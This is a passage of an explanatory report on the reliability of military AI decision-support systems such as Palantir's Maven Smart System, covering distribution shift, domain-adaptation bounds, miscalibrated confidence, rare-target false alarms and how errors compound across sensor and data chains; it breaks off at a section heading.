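# Brittleness and robustness of military AI decision-support systems

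## Military decision-support systems and the meaning of brittle and robust

A military AI decision-support system (AI-DSS) is software that uses artificial intelligence to gather, sort and interpret information and to suggest options to a person, who then decides. Armed forces use such systems to find targets in drone video, follow their own and enemy units on one map, plan strikes and schedule repairs. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea of AI decision support to the 1970s, when programmers wrote long decision trees by hand. Developers now mostly train the software on examples.

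With an AI-DSS, a person makes the decision, whereas an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without human input at the time. This distinction depends more on how the software is used than on the software itself. As Arthur Holland Michel points out in *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, a study for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the same target-recognition and planning tools can serve either purpose. The distinction can also be much less clear in practice than in definition, because a system that combines many steps into one recommendation may, he warns, leave the human with nothing to do except approve or reject it.

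### One report, from sensor to screen

*Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a study from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes an AI-DSS by six functions: ingest, generate, enable, automate, share and interface. To illustrate them with a single report, suppose a drone films a rocket launcher at the edge of a wood.

First the system has to *ingest* the video, which means storing it and linking it to the other information it holds about that place, such as radio intercepts, weather, the positions of friendly units and last week's intelligence report. Ideally, the result is a knowledge base that the system updates in near real time. But much military information sits in slides and in spreadsheets that only one unit uses, and the CSET paper describes access to it as a bigger obstacle than writing the software. The paper also notes that the US Army's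 own supply reports have a reputation for gaps and mistakes.

Next the system *generates* information from the knowledge base that is useful to each user. It shows the officer in charge of a corps's artillery that the launcher is a likely threat, gives it a priority, and suggests which battery could best hit it. It warns a supply planner that the same battery will soon run short of shells. *Enable* means that users can build their own displays and rearrange the order of work, so the artillery officer and the supply planner need not use the same display.

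The launcher is now a symbol on a commander's map with a recommendation attached. If the commander approves a strike, the *automate* function writes and sends the order. The *interface* function transfers it to the older system that the Army and Marine Corps use to control artillery, so nobody has to retype the coordinates. The *share* function sends the picture to other authorised users, leaving out anything they aren't cleared to see. Users on weak connections receive the most important items first.

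Under CSET's definition, an AI-DSS does all six of these things. A program that only matches faces would not qualify, although Wood and colleagues count it as an AI-DSS. Their broader usage is more useful for studying failure, because an error in one narrow program near the start of the chain can make the symbol on the commander's map wrong.

### Maven Smart System

The best-documented AI-DSS is the Maven Smart System, which Palantir builds for the US military. It came out of Project Maven, a Pentagon effort that began in 2017. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes the problem the project set out to solve: drones over Iraq and Afghanistan recorded far more video than analysts could watch. In 2022, the technology chief of the satellite company Maxar said that one analyst would need 85 years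 to look through a single day of the firm's images. This is a strong argument for adoption, because without an imperfect machine, often nobody would see the footage at all.

Google was an early partner in Project Maven but left in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took over. The name "Project Maven" still refers to a wider programme, which includes the target-recognition models that send their results to the Maven Smart System.

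The system mainly does data fusion, which means combining reports from several sensors or databases into one picture. In 2024 the version at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 sources, including drone video, several kinds of radar, intercepted signals and written documents. Before that, analysts went from terminal to terminal and sometimes carried printouts between them. Drew Cukor, the founding director of Project Maven, recalled in an interview that staff spent 97 percent of their time collecting data and 3 percent analysing it. These figures are not measurements, but they suggest why the system is appealing.

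The Army's XVIII Airborne Corps first tried the system in August 2020, in a test that Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco say did not go especially well. By 2022 it was central to how the corps chose targets. In a joint analysis, the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory and CSET later credited it with large savings in staff. *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024) reports that a May 2024 contract opened the system to thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that run US operations by region or function. By early 2026 every combatant command had licences. A Pentagon official quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) put the number of users at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September, after the war with Iran had begun. In October the Marine Corps opened the system to all its commands,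 including the reserves. According to *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026), officials say it processes about six million pages of text a day.

Maven's range of uses has also grown. *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026), a profile of the Pentagon's AI chief, lists logistics, readiness and budgeting among them. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quotes Stanley as saying that it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older data-analysis systems. All these figures measure Maven's spread rather than its accuracy.

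The system combines three quite different technologies. Early in the process, an image recognition model finds possible targets in satellite pictures or live drone video and draws a yellow box around each one, and a human analyst can confirm or correct the label. Ordinary database and workflow software handles most of the remaining work. It puts everything on the map, and when a user picks a target, it lists nearby aircraft or other weapons and compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel. An algorithm can rank these options, though much of that ranking is arithmetic on database entries. Language models, the technology behind chatbots, were added last. They answer questions in plain English, search documents that users upload, and help staff build small tools without writing code.

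Sources disagree about how much the language models matter. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (March 2026) describes Anthropic's Claude, the model then in use, as an add-on. The data fusion and damage assessment are older than any language model, and by this account Claude helped coordinate the other parts but did not itself recommend targets. In an interview that CSIS cites, a former technology chief of Maven gave such models a bigger role, saying they can help analysts interpret an enemy's intent, develop possible plans and spot patterns across thousands of detections. The two accounts are partly compatible. Defense One's argument shows that Maven can run without a language model, but the model could still have more than a little influence on people's judgement while it is in use.

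### From fuel calculators to chatbots

Decision-support systems range from simple to complicated, and Maven is at the complicated end. At the simple end is a program that uses an aircraft's fuel and speed to calculate how far it can fly. A person wrote the rule, and the same input always gives the same answer. Expert systems are larger collections of such rules, meant to capture what specialists know. The American air-defence systems Patriot and Aegis contained expert systems in the 1980s. Once operators had switched on the automatic mode, Patriot and Aegis could fire at incoming missiles and aircraft automatically, so even these early systems could go beyond decision support to autonomous attack. The ICRC study cites a finding that rule-based systems of that period became impossible to maintain when their designers added too many rules.

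Developers train single-task classifiers on many labelled examples, such as pictures, instead of writing down what a missile looks like. The software scores a new picture by its resemblance to the old ones. Clearview AI's face-matching program, which the company has offered to Ukraine, is a single-task classifier. So is a Primer product that picks Russian speech out of intercepted radio traffic, translates it and summarises it. Fusion platforms such as Maven or Ukraine's Delta combine many sources and usually several classifiers.

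Language-model assistants are the newest type. In August 2026, ChatGPT and Grok joined Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon portal (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). These assistants do not all carry the same risk. The Pentagon's GAMECHANGER tool avoids many of the mistakes that chatbots make when they compose answers, because it uses a language model mostly to find policy documents and much less to write text.

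Wood and colleagues build on this variety in *Stop Saying "AI"*, arguing that a criticism of one type of system often doesn't apply to another. They compare three products. With Clearview, the obvious worries are false matches and bias linked to people's appearance. Worries about appearance hardly arise for Primer's audio tool, but it may flag a harmless local expression as suspicious if it has learned too little of the dialect. The screen design of a fusion platform can encourage automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

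The argument is sound but has a limit, which the authors partly acknowledge. A platform that contains a face matcher inherits the face matcher's faults, so criticism of the matcher also applies to the platform, even where it does not apply to audio systems. The authors also make the kind of generalization they object to once, when they introduce target recommendation by remarking on "how brittle AI systems can be" without saying which systems. The rule should apply to praise as well, since a good record for Maven's image recognition would give a buyer no evidence about its language model.

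### What the four words mean

*Brittleness* is a sharp loss of performance when conditions move slightly outside those a system was built or trained for. Wood and colleagues give a hypothetical example from aircraft maintenance. A model learns from past records when to replace parts, on the assumption that the owner wants each aircraft to last. In a war of attrition, however, commanders expect to lose many aircraft soon and want only enough upkeep to get them into the air. The engines and sensors are the same, but the purpose of maintenance has changed, and the model may keep recommending overhauls for aircraft that will soon be lost. The example is useful because the problem arises without an enemy tampering with the software.

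*Robustness* means maintaining acceptable performance across a stated range of changed conditions. For example, an army might need a program to find at least nine in ten trucks in drone video, by day, in clear air, dust or light rain. A program that does this in all three kinds of weather is robust for this job.

A system is robust for a task *T*, over a set of conditions *C*, at a level *p*, if its performance on *T* stays at or above *p* under every condition in *C*. A claim of robustness that leaves out any of the three cannot be tested. If a program detects vehicles reliably in desert daylight, that result does not show how well it will detect them on a snowfield at night. It also does not show how well the program can tell military trucks from civilian ones, which is a different task even in the same desert. The acceptable level of performance depends on the use. Missing one vehicle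 in ten may be acceptable when estimating traffic on a road, but not when warning of rocket launchers.

The word "every" matters because an average can hide poor performance in some conditions. Suppose a program finds 98 percent of trucks in clear weather and 50 percent in fog, and one day in ten is foggy. Over the year it finds about 93 percent, but an enemy who knows about the weakness will move on foggy days, when the program finds only half the trucks.

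A large amount of training data does not guarantee robustness either. Wood and colleagues question a South Korean anti-tank missile whose makers advertise training on more than 800,000 image frames. They calculate that the frames would run for between 3.7 and 9.25 hours as film. The comparison is a bit unfair, since 800,000 well-chosen stills could cover far more situations than nine hours of continuous video, and Wood and colleagues concede that the makers probably chose with care. But it does show that the advertisement leaves out which weather, terrain and disguises the frames contain.

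A system can also behave repeatably without being robust. The fuel calculator always gives the same answer for the same inputs, but if its formula ignores headwinds, that answer will be wrong whenever there is a headwind. An engineer can read the formula and see that wind is missing, whereas a trained model may have no such formula to read.

*Graceful degradation* means losing performance gradually and visibly instead of suddenly and silently. Suppose jamming leaves a front-line unit's data link with very little capacity. A system with the *share* function that CSET describes would send threat warnings first and hold back supply updates. The degradation is graceful if the unit's screen makes clear that the updates have stopped. If the screen still shows yesterday's ammunition stocks as current, the loss is silent, and someone may plan an attack that relies on shells the unit no longer has.

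*Resilience* is the ability of the whole organisation, people and machines together, to notice failure, keep operating and recover, including from events nobody planned for. Maven's change of models in 2026 is an example. After Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed over limits on the use of Claude, the department designated the company a supply-chain risk and had to find other models. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, said in September that all the Maven work had moved "months ago" and that relying on one model had been a mistake (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Palantir's technology chief said the change had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*).

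Both men have an interest in saying so, and neither offered a measurement. The department also had months to make the switch, whereas it would have only minutes after a cyberattack or a cut cable. Still, the organisation did lose a component and carry on, which is stronger evidence than a written plan. Test results for Maven with Claude do not automatically hold for Maven with ChatGPT or Grok, because changing the model makes it a different system.

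### Many domains and an opponent

The battlespace is everything that affects a military operation: land, sea, air, space, cyberspace, the electromagnetic spectrum, and the people and time involved. A system that covers all of it has to handle more kinds of data, and each kind can be missing or wrong for different reasons. Clouds can block a satellite camera's view of the ground, a ship's crew can switch off the transmitter that broadcasts its position, and anyone can post false information on social media.

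The number of links grows faster than the number of sources. With 179 sources, 15,931 pairs could give conflicting information about the same place. Most pairs never will, because they cover different things, but no test team can try every combination. Plans also contain links. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, of CSET, describe how US planners build a day of air operations by matching targets to weapons, weapons to aircraft, and aircraft to crews, escorts, refuelling tankers and radio frequencies. Doctrine allows 72 hours for this. Software could shorten it a great deal, and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco make a good case for trying, but a wrong entry about the target would still affect every choice that depends on it.

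Fog and bad data affect civilian software too, but military systems also face an opponent who studies them. The ICRC observes that adversaries in war behave in deliberately deceptive ways that can quickly make training data obsolete. Adversaries can also choose where to act. They may put out decoys for the camera, jam the link, break into the database or plant a false report online. Only one of these has to work, and the commander's map looks equally tidy in each case.

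## Theory: why a model fails outside the conditions it learned from

A detector can find trucks in the desert and miss them in a forest without malfunctioning. Developers adjust such a model until it makes few mistakes on its training pictures, then test it on other pictures picked at random from the same collection. If the collection contains no forests, a model with a good test score could perform at almost any level in a forest. A *distribution shift* is a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it receives in use.

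### What a good test score guarantees

In symbols, developers look for a model *f* with a low value of

R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)]

Here X is a picture, Y is its correct label, ℓ is the penalty for a wrong answer, and E is the average over the distribution P that the training pictures came from. A test on pictures held back from training estimates the same average. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) explains that passing such a test gives a guarantee about future data from P. Forest pictures come from a different distribution, so R(f) does not include them.

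A high score in the desert does not guarantee that a model has learned what a truck looks like. D'Amour and colleagues retrained production-grade systems for image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and health records, changing only arbitrary details such as the random numbers used to start training. The retrained copies did about equally well on ordinary tests but behaved differently from each other when conditions changed. Many solutions fit the training data, and each training run arrived at one of them more or less by accident. So an army that retrains a detector and gets the same test score as before can't assume that the new copy will behave like the old one on a new front.

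In other cases, the wrong rule fits the training data best. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer model that relied heavily on the ink doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The ink predicted cancer well in the training pictures, but patients who have not yet seen a doctor have no ink on their skin. Similarly, a launcher detector could learn to rely on concrete parking pads if most of its training pictures came from military bases.

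### A bound on the error in a new place

The standard mathematical result about this problem comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. Suppose an army has trained a launcher detector *h* over desert, the source S, and wants to use it over farmland, the target T. It has plenty of farmland pictures but nobody has labelled them. For yes-or-no questions such as "is this a launcher?", the theorem states that

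εₜ(h) ≤ εₛ(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

The left side is the share of vehicles that the detector gets wrong over farmland. The right side is a ceiling on that share.

The source error, εₛ(h), is the share it gets wrong over desert. Ordinary training reduces only this term.

The divergence, d(S, T), measures how different the two terrains are for this kind of detector. Any two detectors that the developers could have ended up with will disagree about vehicles at some rate over desert and at some rate over farmland. Half the divergence is the largest difference between those two rates that any pair produces. Disagreement matters because when two detectors give different answers about the same vehicle, one of them must be wrong. The retrained copies in D'Amour's experiments, for example, agreed on the familiar data and disagreed elsewhere. Measuring divergence requires no labels. In practice, developers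 can approximate it by training another classifier to tell desert pictures from farmland pictures. If that classifier does little better than guessing, the divergence is small.

The last term, λ, is the lowest combined error that any single available detector can achieve across both terrains. It is large when no one rule works well in both places. For example, every long truck with a canvas cover in the desert may have been a launcher, while farmers in the new region use the same trucks to carry grain. No detector that goes by appearance can then be right in both. Unlike the divergence, λ can only be measured with labelled pictures from the farmland, which the army doesn't have.

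If the source error is 5 percent, half the divergence is 20 percent and λ is 4 percent, the detector will get at most 29 percent of farmland vehicles wrong. The real figure may be much lower, since a high upper bound means only that a high error rate is possible.

In practice the army has to estimate the divergence from a limited number of pictures, and the full theorem adds a term for that:

4 √[(2v log(2m) + log(2/δ)) / m]

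*m* is the number of unlabelled pictures from each terrain, *v* measures how flexible the family of detectors is, and the bound holds with probability 1 − δ. With a million pictures from each terrain, a *v* of 1,000 and δ at 5 percent, this term alone comes to about 0.68. Modern image models are far more flexible than that, so the formula usually guarantees nothing for them, but it is useful as a list of what can go wrong.

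*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) proves that, without labels from the new place, no algorithm can be guaranteed to succeed unless the two sets of pictures are similar and some single detector works well on both. Both conditions are necessary even if identical pictures always have the same correct label.

Newer measures of distance have made the divergence term more useful. In *OT on the Map*, Zhang, Betti and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers in one country, tested them in another and compared them with classifiers trained locally. On satellite images from 25 countries, their distance measure, which needed only the images' coordinates, had a rank correlation of about 0.65 with the loss of accuracy (1 would be a perfect match). On a set of holiday-style photographs from Flickr, distance in kilometres had a correlation of 0.42, against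 0.71 for a comparison of the images themselves. A planner could calculate one of the newer measures before sending a detector to a new theatre, and shouldn't assume that the detector will work in the next province because it is near. But on another set of photographs the best correlation was only 0.34, and no measure that ignores labels can detect a high λ.

### Terrain, sensors, time and the opponent

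**Terrain and weather** change what surrounds an object and how much of it is visible. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with overhead pictures of Houston, Russia and Germany. A model that learned to find flooded buildings in Houston was trained on one style of roof, street and vegetation, and may do badly in the other two places. This shift mostly raises the divergence. What counts as a flooded building is the same in all three places, so a good rule for all of them probably exists, and pictures from Russia and Germany would help a developer find it.

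**The sensor and the viewing angle** can change while the scene stays the same. A missile on its truck is a long shape from the side and a narrow rectangle from above. Cameras also differ in resolution, colour and electronic noise. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested 16 image models on satellite and aerial images with simulated faults. The models' average accuracy was 84 percent on clean images. At the third of five severity levels, motion blur reduced it to 66 percent and sensor noise to 15 percent. A test with blur therefore can't replace a test with noise, though the results don't prove that noise is the greater danger in the field, because the severity levels for blur and noise aren't on a common scale.

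**The passage of time** makes a model out of date even if it is used in the same place. Probasco and colleagues recall that models of shopping, traffic and supply chains began to fail in 2020, when the pandemic changed people's habits. In war, units receive new vehicles, repair old ones with different parts and abandon their peacetime routines. Whitty, a Marine officer, proposes in *The Battle with Data* (2022) that armed forces track how current a model is, as they do with a pilot's qualifications, but concedes that retraining may be hard to do at the pace of battle.

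**An opponent** differs from all of these because the opponent reacts to the detector. An enemy who suspects that software is looking for a certain vehicle can change its appearance, move it differently or make harmless things resemble it. Making harmless things resemble the vehicle is especially troublesome because it raises λ, as similar pictures now need different labels. Deception also undermines the theorem's assumption that the target is a fixed distribution that one can sample. Last week's pictures of the front show what the enemy did before learning about the system, and may be a poor guide to what the enemy will do next week.

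These causes often occur together, and no model can withstand all of them. *Shifts 2.0* (2022), a collection of test data from real shifts, draws this conclusion from a general theorem about learning.

### Why more data is hard to get

The usual remedy for distribution shift is to collect examples from the new conditions. Makers of driverless cars can do this by sending out more cars, but the Defense One article *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* notes that pedestrians and streetlights are much easier to photograph from many angles than Chinese or Russian missiles. Armed forces may also have vast amounts of one kind of imagery, such as overhead video, and hardly any of another. They are least likely to have the examples they need most, because opponents hide their most valuable equipment best.

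Analysts also have to label the training pictures. Suppose one vehicle in a hundred is a launcher, and developers want 100 examples of launchers for every combination of five terrains, four kinds of weather and three viewing angles. That makes 60 combinations and 6,000 launchers. To find that many in ordinary footage, analysts would have to look at about 600,000 vehicles. If the enemy then repainted its launchers, some of the pictures would become useless.

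Developers also can't safely skip most of the combinations. Jatho and Kroll (2022) write in *Artificial Intelligence*, an essay for the US Naval Institute, that training on one kind of image distortion can bring a model up to human performance on that distortion without improving it on others. Simulation can fill some gaps. Probasco and colleagues think it works best for equipment such as missiles, tanks and ships, whose mechanics engineers understand and can test. A programmer can simulate a launcher's shape correctly from every angle but still has to guess where an enemy crew would hide it.

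### Rare targets and false alarms

The rarity of targets also makes a detector's alerts less reliable than its error rates suggest. In a hypothetical area with 10,000 vehicles, 100 are launchers. A detector finds 90 percent of the launchers and wrongly flags 5 percent of the other vehicles. It produces 90 correct alerts and 495 false ones, so only about 15 percent of its alerts are right.

In an area with the same mix of vehicles but unfamiliar terrain, the detector might find 60 percent of launchers and wrongly flag 15 percent of the other vehicles. It would then raise 60 correct alerts and 1,485 false ones, so about 4 percent of its alerts would be right. Overall accuracy, the share of all 10,000 vehicles that it classifies correctly, would fall only from 95 to 85 percent. Accuracy is a poor guide here because a program that never raised an alert would score 99 percent.

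The share of correct alerts can also fall without any change in the detector's error rates. If only 10 of the 10,000 vehicles are launchers, the original detector produces 9 correct alerts and about 500 false ones, so less than 2 percent of its alerts are correct. An opponent can cause this by moving most of the launchers elsewhere.

There is a good case for using even the degraded detector to decide where to look first. Analysts who check its 1,545 alerts find 60 launchers, about four times the 15 or so they would expect to find by checking 1,545 vehicles at random. The detector becomes dangerous when a commander who got used to its performance in the first area treats an alert as a probable launcher, or when the staff has time to check 600 alerts a day but receives 1,500.

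### Why the confidence score stays high

Many systems show a confidence score next to each label, but the score may not fall in unfamiliar conditions. A model with good *calibration* is right about 90 percent of the time when its confidence is 90 percent. Good calibration on familiar data doesn't guarantee it in other conditions.

Part of the reason is how classifiers compute the score. Suppose a model has three categories, launcher, truck and bus, and gives a picture raw scores of 6, 2 and 1. The usual formula raises the number *e*, about 2.718, to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum. Launcher gets 98 percent. The next picture shows a crane, which resembles none of the three, and the raw scores are −4, −8 and −9. Launcher gets 98 percent again, because the formula depends only on the differences between scores. The percentages must add up to 100 across the model's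 categories, which don't include "none of these". Jatho and Kroll similarly say that targeting software gives an answer even when no pattern it has learned applies.

Experiments by Lehmann and colleagues show how much a model's confidence can differ from its accuracy. As simulated cloud thickened, the average accuracy of their 16 models fell from 84 percent to 34 percent and then to 15 percent. Thick cloud hides the ground, so any model would have lost accuracy. A well-calibrated model would also have become less confident, but almost all of these became overconfident. The gap between confidence and accuracy averaged about 4 percentage points on clean images. Under the thickest cloud, the gap ranged from 32 to 82 points, depending on the model.

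Lehmann and colleagues also offer a possible explanation. A model first turns a picture into a list of numbers and then calculates its answer from the list. In models trained on satellite and aerial images, clouds changed this list relatively little, and the confidence calculated from it also changed little. They call this a hypothesis because their evidence is a correlation. It suggests a trade-off, since developers often want a model to ignore superficial changes in a picture, but a model that ignores clouds may not lower its confidence when they cover the scene.

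A common safeguard is to let the software handle confident cases and send doubtful ones to a person. This worked badly under heavy cloud because the models gave many wrong answers with high confidence. A buyer cannot solve this by choosing the model with the best calibration on clean images. Lehmann and colleagues ranked the models by calibration on clean images and again under moderate cloud, and the two rankings were almost unrelated.

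Their clouds were artificial, but the pattern also occurs with real sensors. In the Air Force test reported by Defense One, a missile detector was correct about 25 percent of the time but 90 percent confident. Other researchers, such as Ekim, Tadesse and colleagues in *Distribution Shifts at Scale* (2024), try to detect unfamiliar pictures separately instead of relying on the confidence score.

### Missiles, coins and enemy commanders

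In the examples so far, the right answer already exists when the software gives its own, since a vehicle either is a launcher or isn't. Forecasts are harder. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, by Probasco and colleagues, divides them into two groups. Some rest on physical laws and good measurements, such as a forecast of where a ballistic missile will land. Others depend on what people will decide, such as whether a city will revolt or which way an army will advance. The paper argues that the second group needs much more scrutiny.

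Weather forecasts are reliable only for about a week, even though meteorologists understand the physics, have enormous records and collect measurements in the same atmosphere they are predicting. A forecaster of uprisings has no comparable laws, can infer people's intentions only from what they say and do, and has at most a few hundred past uprisings to learn from. Probasco and colleagues also cite a review of battle models which found that few of those not based on physics had ever been adequately validated.

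Some of the uncertainty would remain even with perfect data. Their example is a fair coin. Flipping it 10,000 times gives the probability of heads to within about one percentage point, but doesn't make the next flip any easier to predict. They apply the same reasoning to questions like where the enemy will move, which they compare to predicting an opponent's choice in rock, paper, scissors.

Commanders are more predictable than a coin toss because fuel, bridges, mud and habit limit what they can do. Software that works out which three of ten roads can carry a tank column has greatly reduced the uncertainty. But commanders, unlike coins, may try to prove a forecast wrong, and one may pick the third-best road precisely because the enemy expects the best. Confidence should therefore be low in any forecast of which usable road a commander will choose, even though the physical limits on movement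 can be calculated.

The wording on the screen can make this clearer. Probasco and colleagues contrast "there is a 90% chance of an uprising" with a statement that unrest followed within a certain number of weeks in 90 percent of past cases with the same warning signs. The second version gives an officer reason to ask how many cases there were. If there were ten, the officer can see that the figure rests on nine events, possibly in different countries.

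### Which tasks should hold up

The theory implies that a task should be robust when the conditions of use resemble those of training, the same rule holds in both, correct examples are plentiful, and nobody gains by making the answer wrong. It should be brittle when several of these are not true. The following predictions apply the theory to some common AI-DSS tasks.

| Task | What supports it | What would upset it | Prediction |
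|---|---|---|---|
| Working out what a sniper can see from a hill | Geometry and a height map | New buildings, an old map | Robust |
| Predicting where a ballistic missile will land | Physics and radar tracks | A missile that manoeuvres, poor tracking | Robust |
| Forecasting one's own fuel needs | Large records of past use | False reports, a new kind of campaign | Robust while reports are honest |
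| Finding common vehicles in familiar terrain | Many labelled pictures | Bad weather, a new sensor | Fairly robust |
| Finding rare launchers in a new region | Few pictures, often from other places | Any of the above, and concealment | Brittle |
| Forecasting an uprising or the enemy's next move | Few past cases, no physical laws | A change of mind | Brittle |

Whitty sorts tasks differently, by how much they involve human relationships and how much harm a mistake can do. On that scheme, developing and prioritising targets is largely technical, though dangerous enough to need a person's approval. The table gives reason for more caution about a model's reliability at this task, because although recognising a launcher takes no insight into human character, the launcher's crew has reason to hide it.

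A robust calculation can also fail because of its inputs. Rob Solly and Daniel Tarshish, in an article for CEPA, a policy institute, cite Mosul in 2014. US Central Command expected Iraqi forces to hold off a few thousand Islamic State fighters, but the Iraqi rolls included "ghost soldiers", who kept half their pay in return for not turning up. This is a case of bad data more than distribution shift, because no improvement to the simple arithmetic of comparing two forces' sizes would have revealed the missing men.

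### The argument from broadly trained models

Much of this theory dates from a time when developers trained a model for one job on one collection of pictures. Now they often adapt a foundation model, which has already learned from an enormous and varied collection. If the training data include deserts, forests, farmland and snow, few places are really new. Broad training therefore lowers the divergence term in the bound, and it may also lower λ by giving the model better features from which to build a rule that works everywhere.

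Recent evidence supports this. Al-Emadi, Yang and Ofli (2026), in *Analysing Satellite Imagery Classification Under Spatial Domain Shift Across Geographic Regions*, compared methods for making a classifier trained in some regions of the world work in others. The techniques designed for this all performed weakly. Simply minimising training error worked better than even recent techniques when the researchers combined it with CLIP, a foundation model trained on pictures and captions from the web. *Rethinking Cross-Generator Image Forgery Detection through DINOv3* (2025) reports that another foundation model, DINOv3, detects fakes well across different image generators. Some skills also transfer well between cities. In *From Symbolic to Geometric* (2026), a language model with added spatial training gave stable results when moved from one city to another on every task except estimating areas,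 where performance fell by 46 percent between Los Angeles and Beijing.

This is clear progress since *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) found that even a thousand times more training data did not come close to closing the gap. But the gap remains. In their 2026 benchmark, *EarthShift*, Doerksen and Kerner tested eight foundation models for satellite and aerial imagery on 11 tasks with real changes of place, time, scale and sensor. The models did about 20 percent worse under the new conditions, whatever their size or design. Performance fell by a similar percentage for generic image models and for models trained from scratch on a single task.

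These results are consistent with each other if broad training raises performance everywhere but does not reduce the proportion lost in new conditions. If that loss is a fifth, a model that scores 95 percent in the conditions it learned from scores 76 percent in new ones, and a model that starts at 80 percent drops to 64. The better model is worth having, and losing a fifth is far from collapse, but neither model would meet a requirement to find nine launchers in ten under the new conditions.

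CLIP is a broad model, but much of its apparent ability to handle unfamiliar images came from having seen similar ones in training. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) examined how well it recognises things in drawings and other artistic images. The researchers trained one version only on natural photographs and another on an equally large mixture that included artistic images. The version trained only on photographs did significantly worse on drawings at every dataset size they tried.

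The benefit of broad training is therefore uneven for a military buyer. It should help most with ordinary terrain and weather, because the web has many pictures of trucks, clouds and fields. The web has far fewer thermal images of a launcher that entered service last year, and none of camouflage that its crew has yet to devise. The image models in these studies are also much narrower than the general-purpose models of late 2026, which may well lose less accuracy when the scene changes in ordinary ways. But even training on every existing photograph would not enable a model to predict which of three open roads an enemy commander will choose.

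## Theory: how errors spread across a multi-domain system, and what resilience requires

An AI-DSS can give a commander bad advice even when every model in it performs as well as it did in testing. Suppose five steps turn a drone's video of a launcher into an order to fire. One model detects a vehicle, and another identifies it as a launcher. Fusion software works out its position, a database check confirms that nothing protected stands there, and a planning tool chooses a battery within range. If each step is right 95 percent of the time and the errors are independent, all five are right in 77 percent of cases (0.95⁵). If a change in conditions lowers each step's accuracy to 85 percent, the figure falls to 44 percent, so a ten-point drop at each step produces a 33-point drop for the whole chain.

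### Errors in a chain

Real errors are unlikely to be independent. If they all fall on the same cases, such as foggy mornings, a chain of five steps that are each 95 percent accurate is right 95 percent of the time. If no two errors coincide, the chain is right 75 percent of the time, so the 77 percent for independent errors is close to the worst case. If staff check every step and catch half of its errors, that 77 percent rises to 88.

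*Evaluation of the Safety Risks in Developing and Implementing Automated Battle Management* (Cruz, Hoopes and colleagues, 2021), a report from the US Naval Postgraduate School, divides an air-defence engagement into four steps: sense, communicate, engage, and assess whether the shot worked. In use these steps form a loop, because the assessment changes what the crew does next. If the software wrongly reports a missile as destroyed, the crew may stop tracking it. Cruz and colleagues also warn that one AI aid may choose the wrong action when another disagrees with it. Testing each aid alone would not reveal that failure.

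The same arithmetic can also support adopting an AI-DSS. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe air planners who keep target lists in spreadsheets and slides, with separate versions at different commands. If a plan needs 30 manual transfers of data and each is right 99 percent of the time, all 30 are right only 74 percent of the time. One shared digital record could remove most of those transfers, so an AI-DSS with imperfect models might still make fewer mistakes than the process it replaced.

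### Sensors that fail together

One remedy for a weak step is to add a second sensor. If a drone and a radar satellite each miss 10 percent of launchers, and their misses are independent, only 1 percent of launchers escape both.

Now suppose that both send their reports over one link, and that an enemy jams it 5 percent of the time. Each sensor still misses 10 percent overall, so during the other 95 percent of the time each misses about 5.3 percent on its own. The share that both miss is

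0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053² ≈ 0.053

or about 5.3 percent, five times the independent figure. A third sensor on the same link would reduce it only to 5.01 percent, whereas three independent sensors would miss 0.1 percent. No number of sensors on that link can get below 5.

These figures also assume that one sighting is enough to raise an alert, a rule that increases false alarms. If each sensor wrongly flags 5 percent of harmless vehicles, the independent pair flags nearly 10 percent. Requiring both sensors to flag a vehicle cuts false alarms to 0.25 percent but raises misses to 19 percent. The staff must therefore decide whether to use the second sensor to reduce misses or false alarms.

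Like a shared link, a shared database can cause sources to fail together. Planners sometimes learn that a target is protected and move it from the target list to a no-strike list. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that staff who work from an obsolete copy of either list may harm civilians or even their own side. Ten sensors could all correctly identify a building on an outdated target list, and the strike would still be wrong. A database failure also played a part in the 2026 strike at Minab, in Iran. A single shared record removes copying errors, but any mistake in it reaches everyone who uses it.

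Two sources that rely on satellite navigation can agree and both be wrong. A drone calculates a launcher's position partly from its own position. If an enemy broadcasts false navigation signals, the drone and a nearby ground team may both put the launcher in the same wrong place, and each report then seems to confirm the other. Headquarters that are far apart share a similar dependence when they use the same software supplier. A faulty update to Maven could reach several combatant commands at once, including those that would normally take over from one another.

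Copied reports are harder to notice. In the earlier example of rare launchers, only about 15 percent of the detector's alerts were right. A second, independent alert about the same vehicle, with the same error rates, would raise that to 77 percent. But if an analyst copies the first alert into an intelligence summary and the fusion software counts the summary as a new source, the screen will also show 77 percent, even though the summary adds no new evidence.

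### Three kinds of complexity

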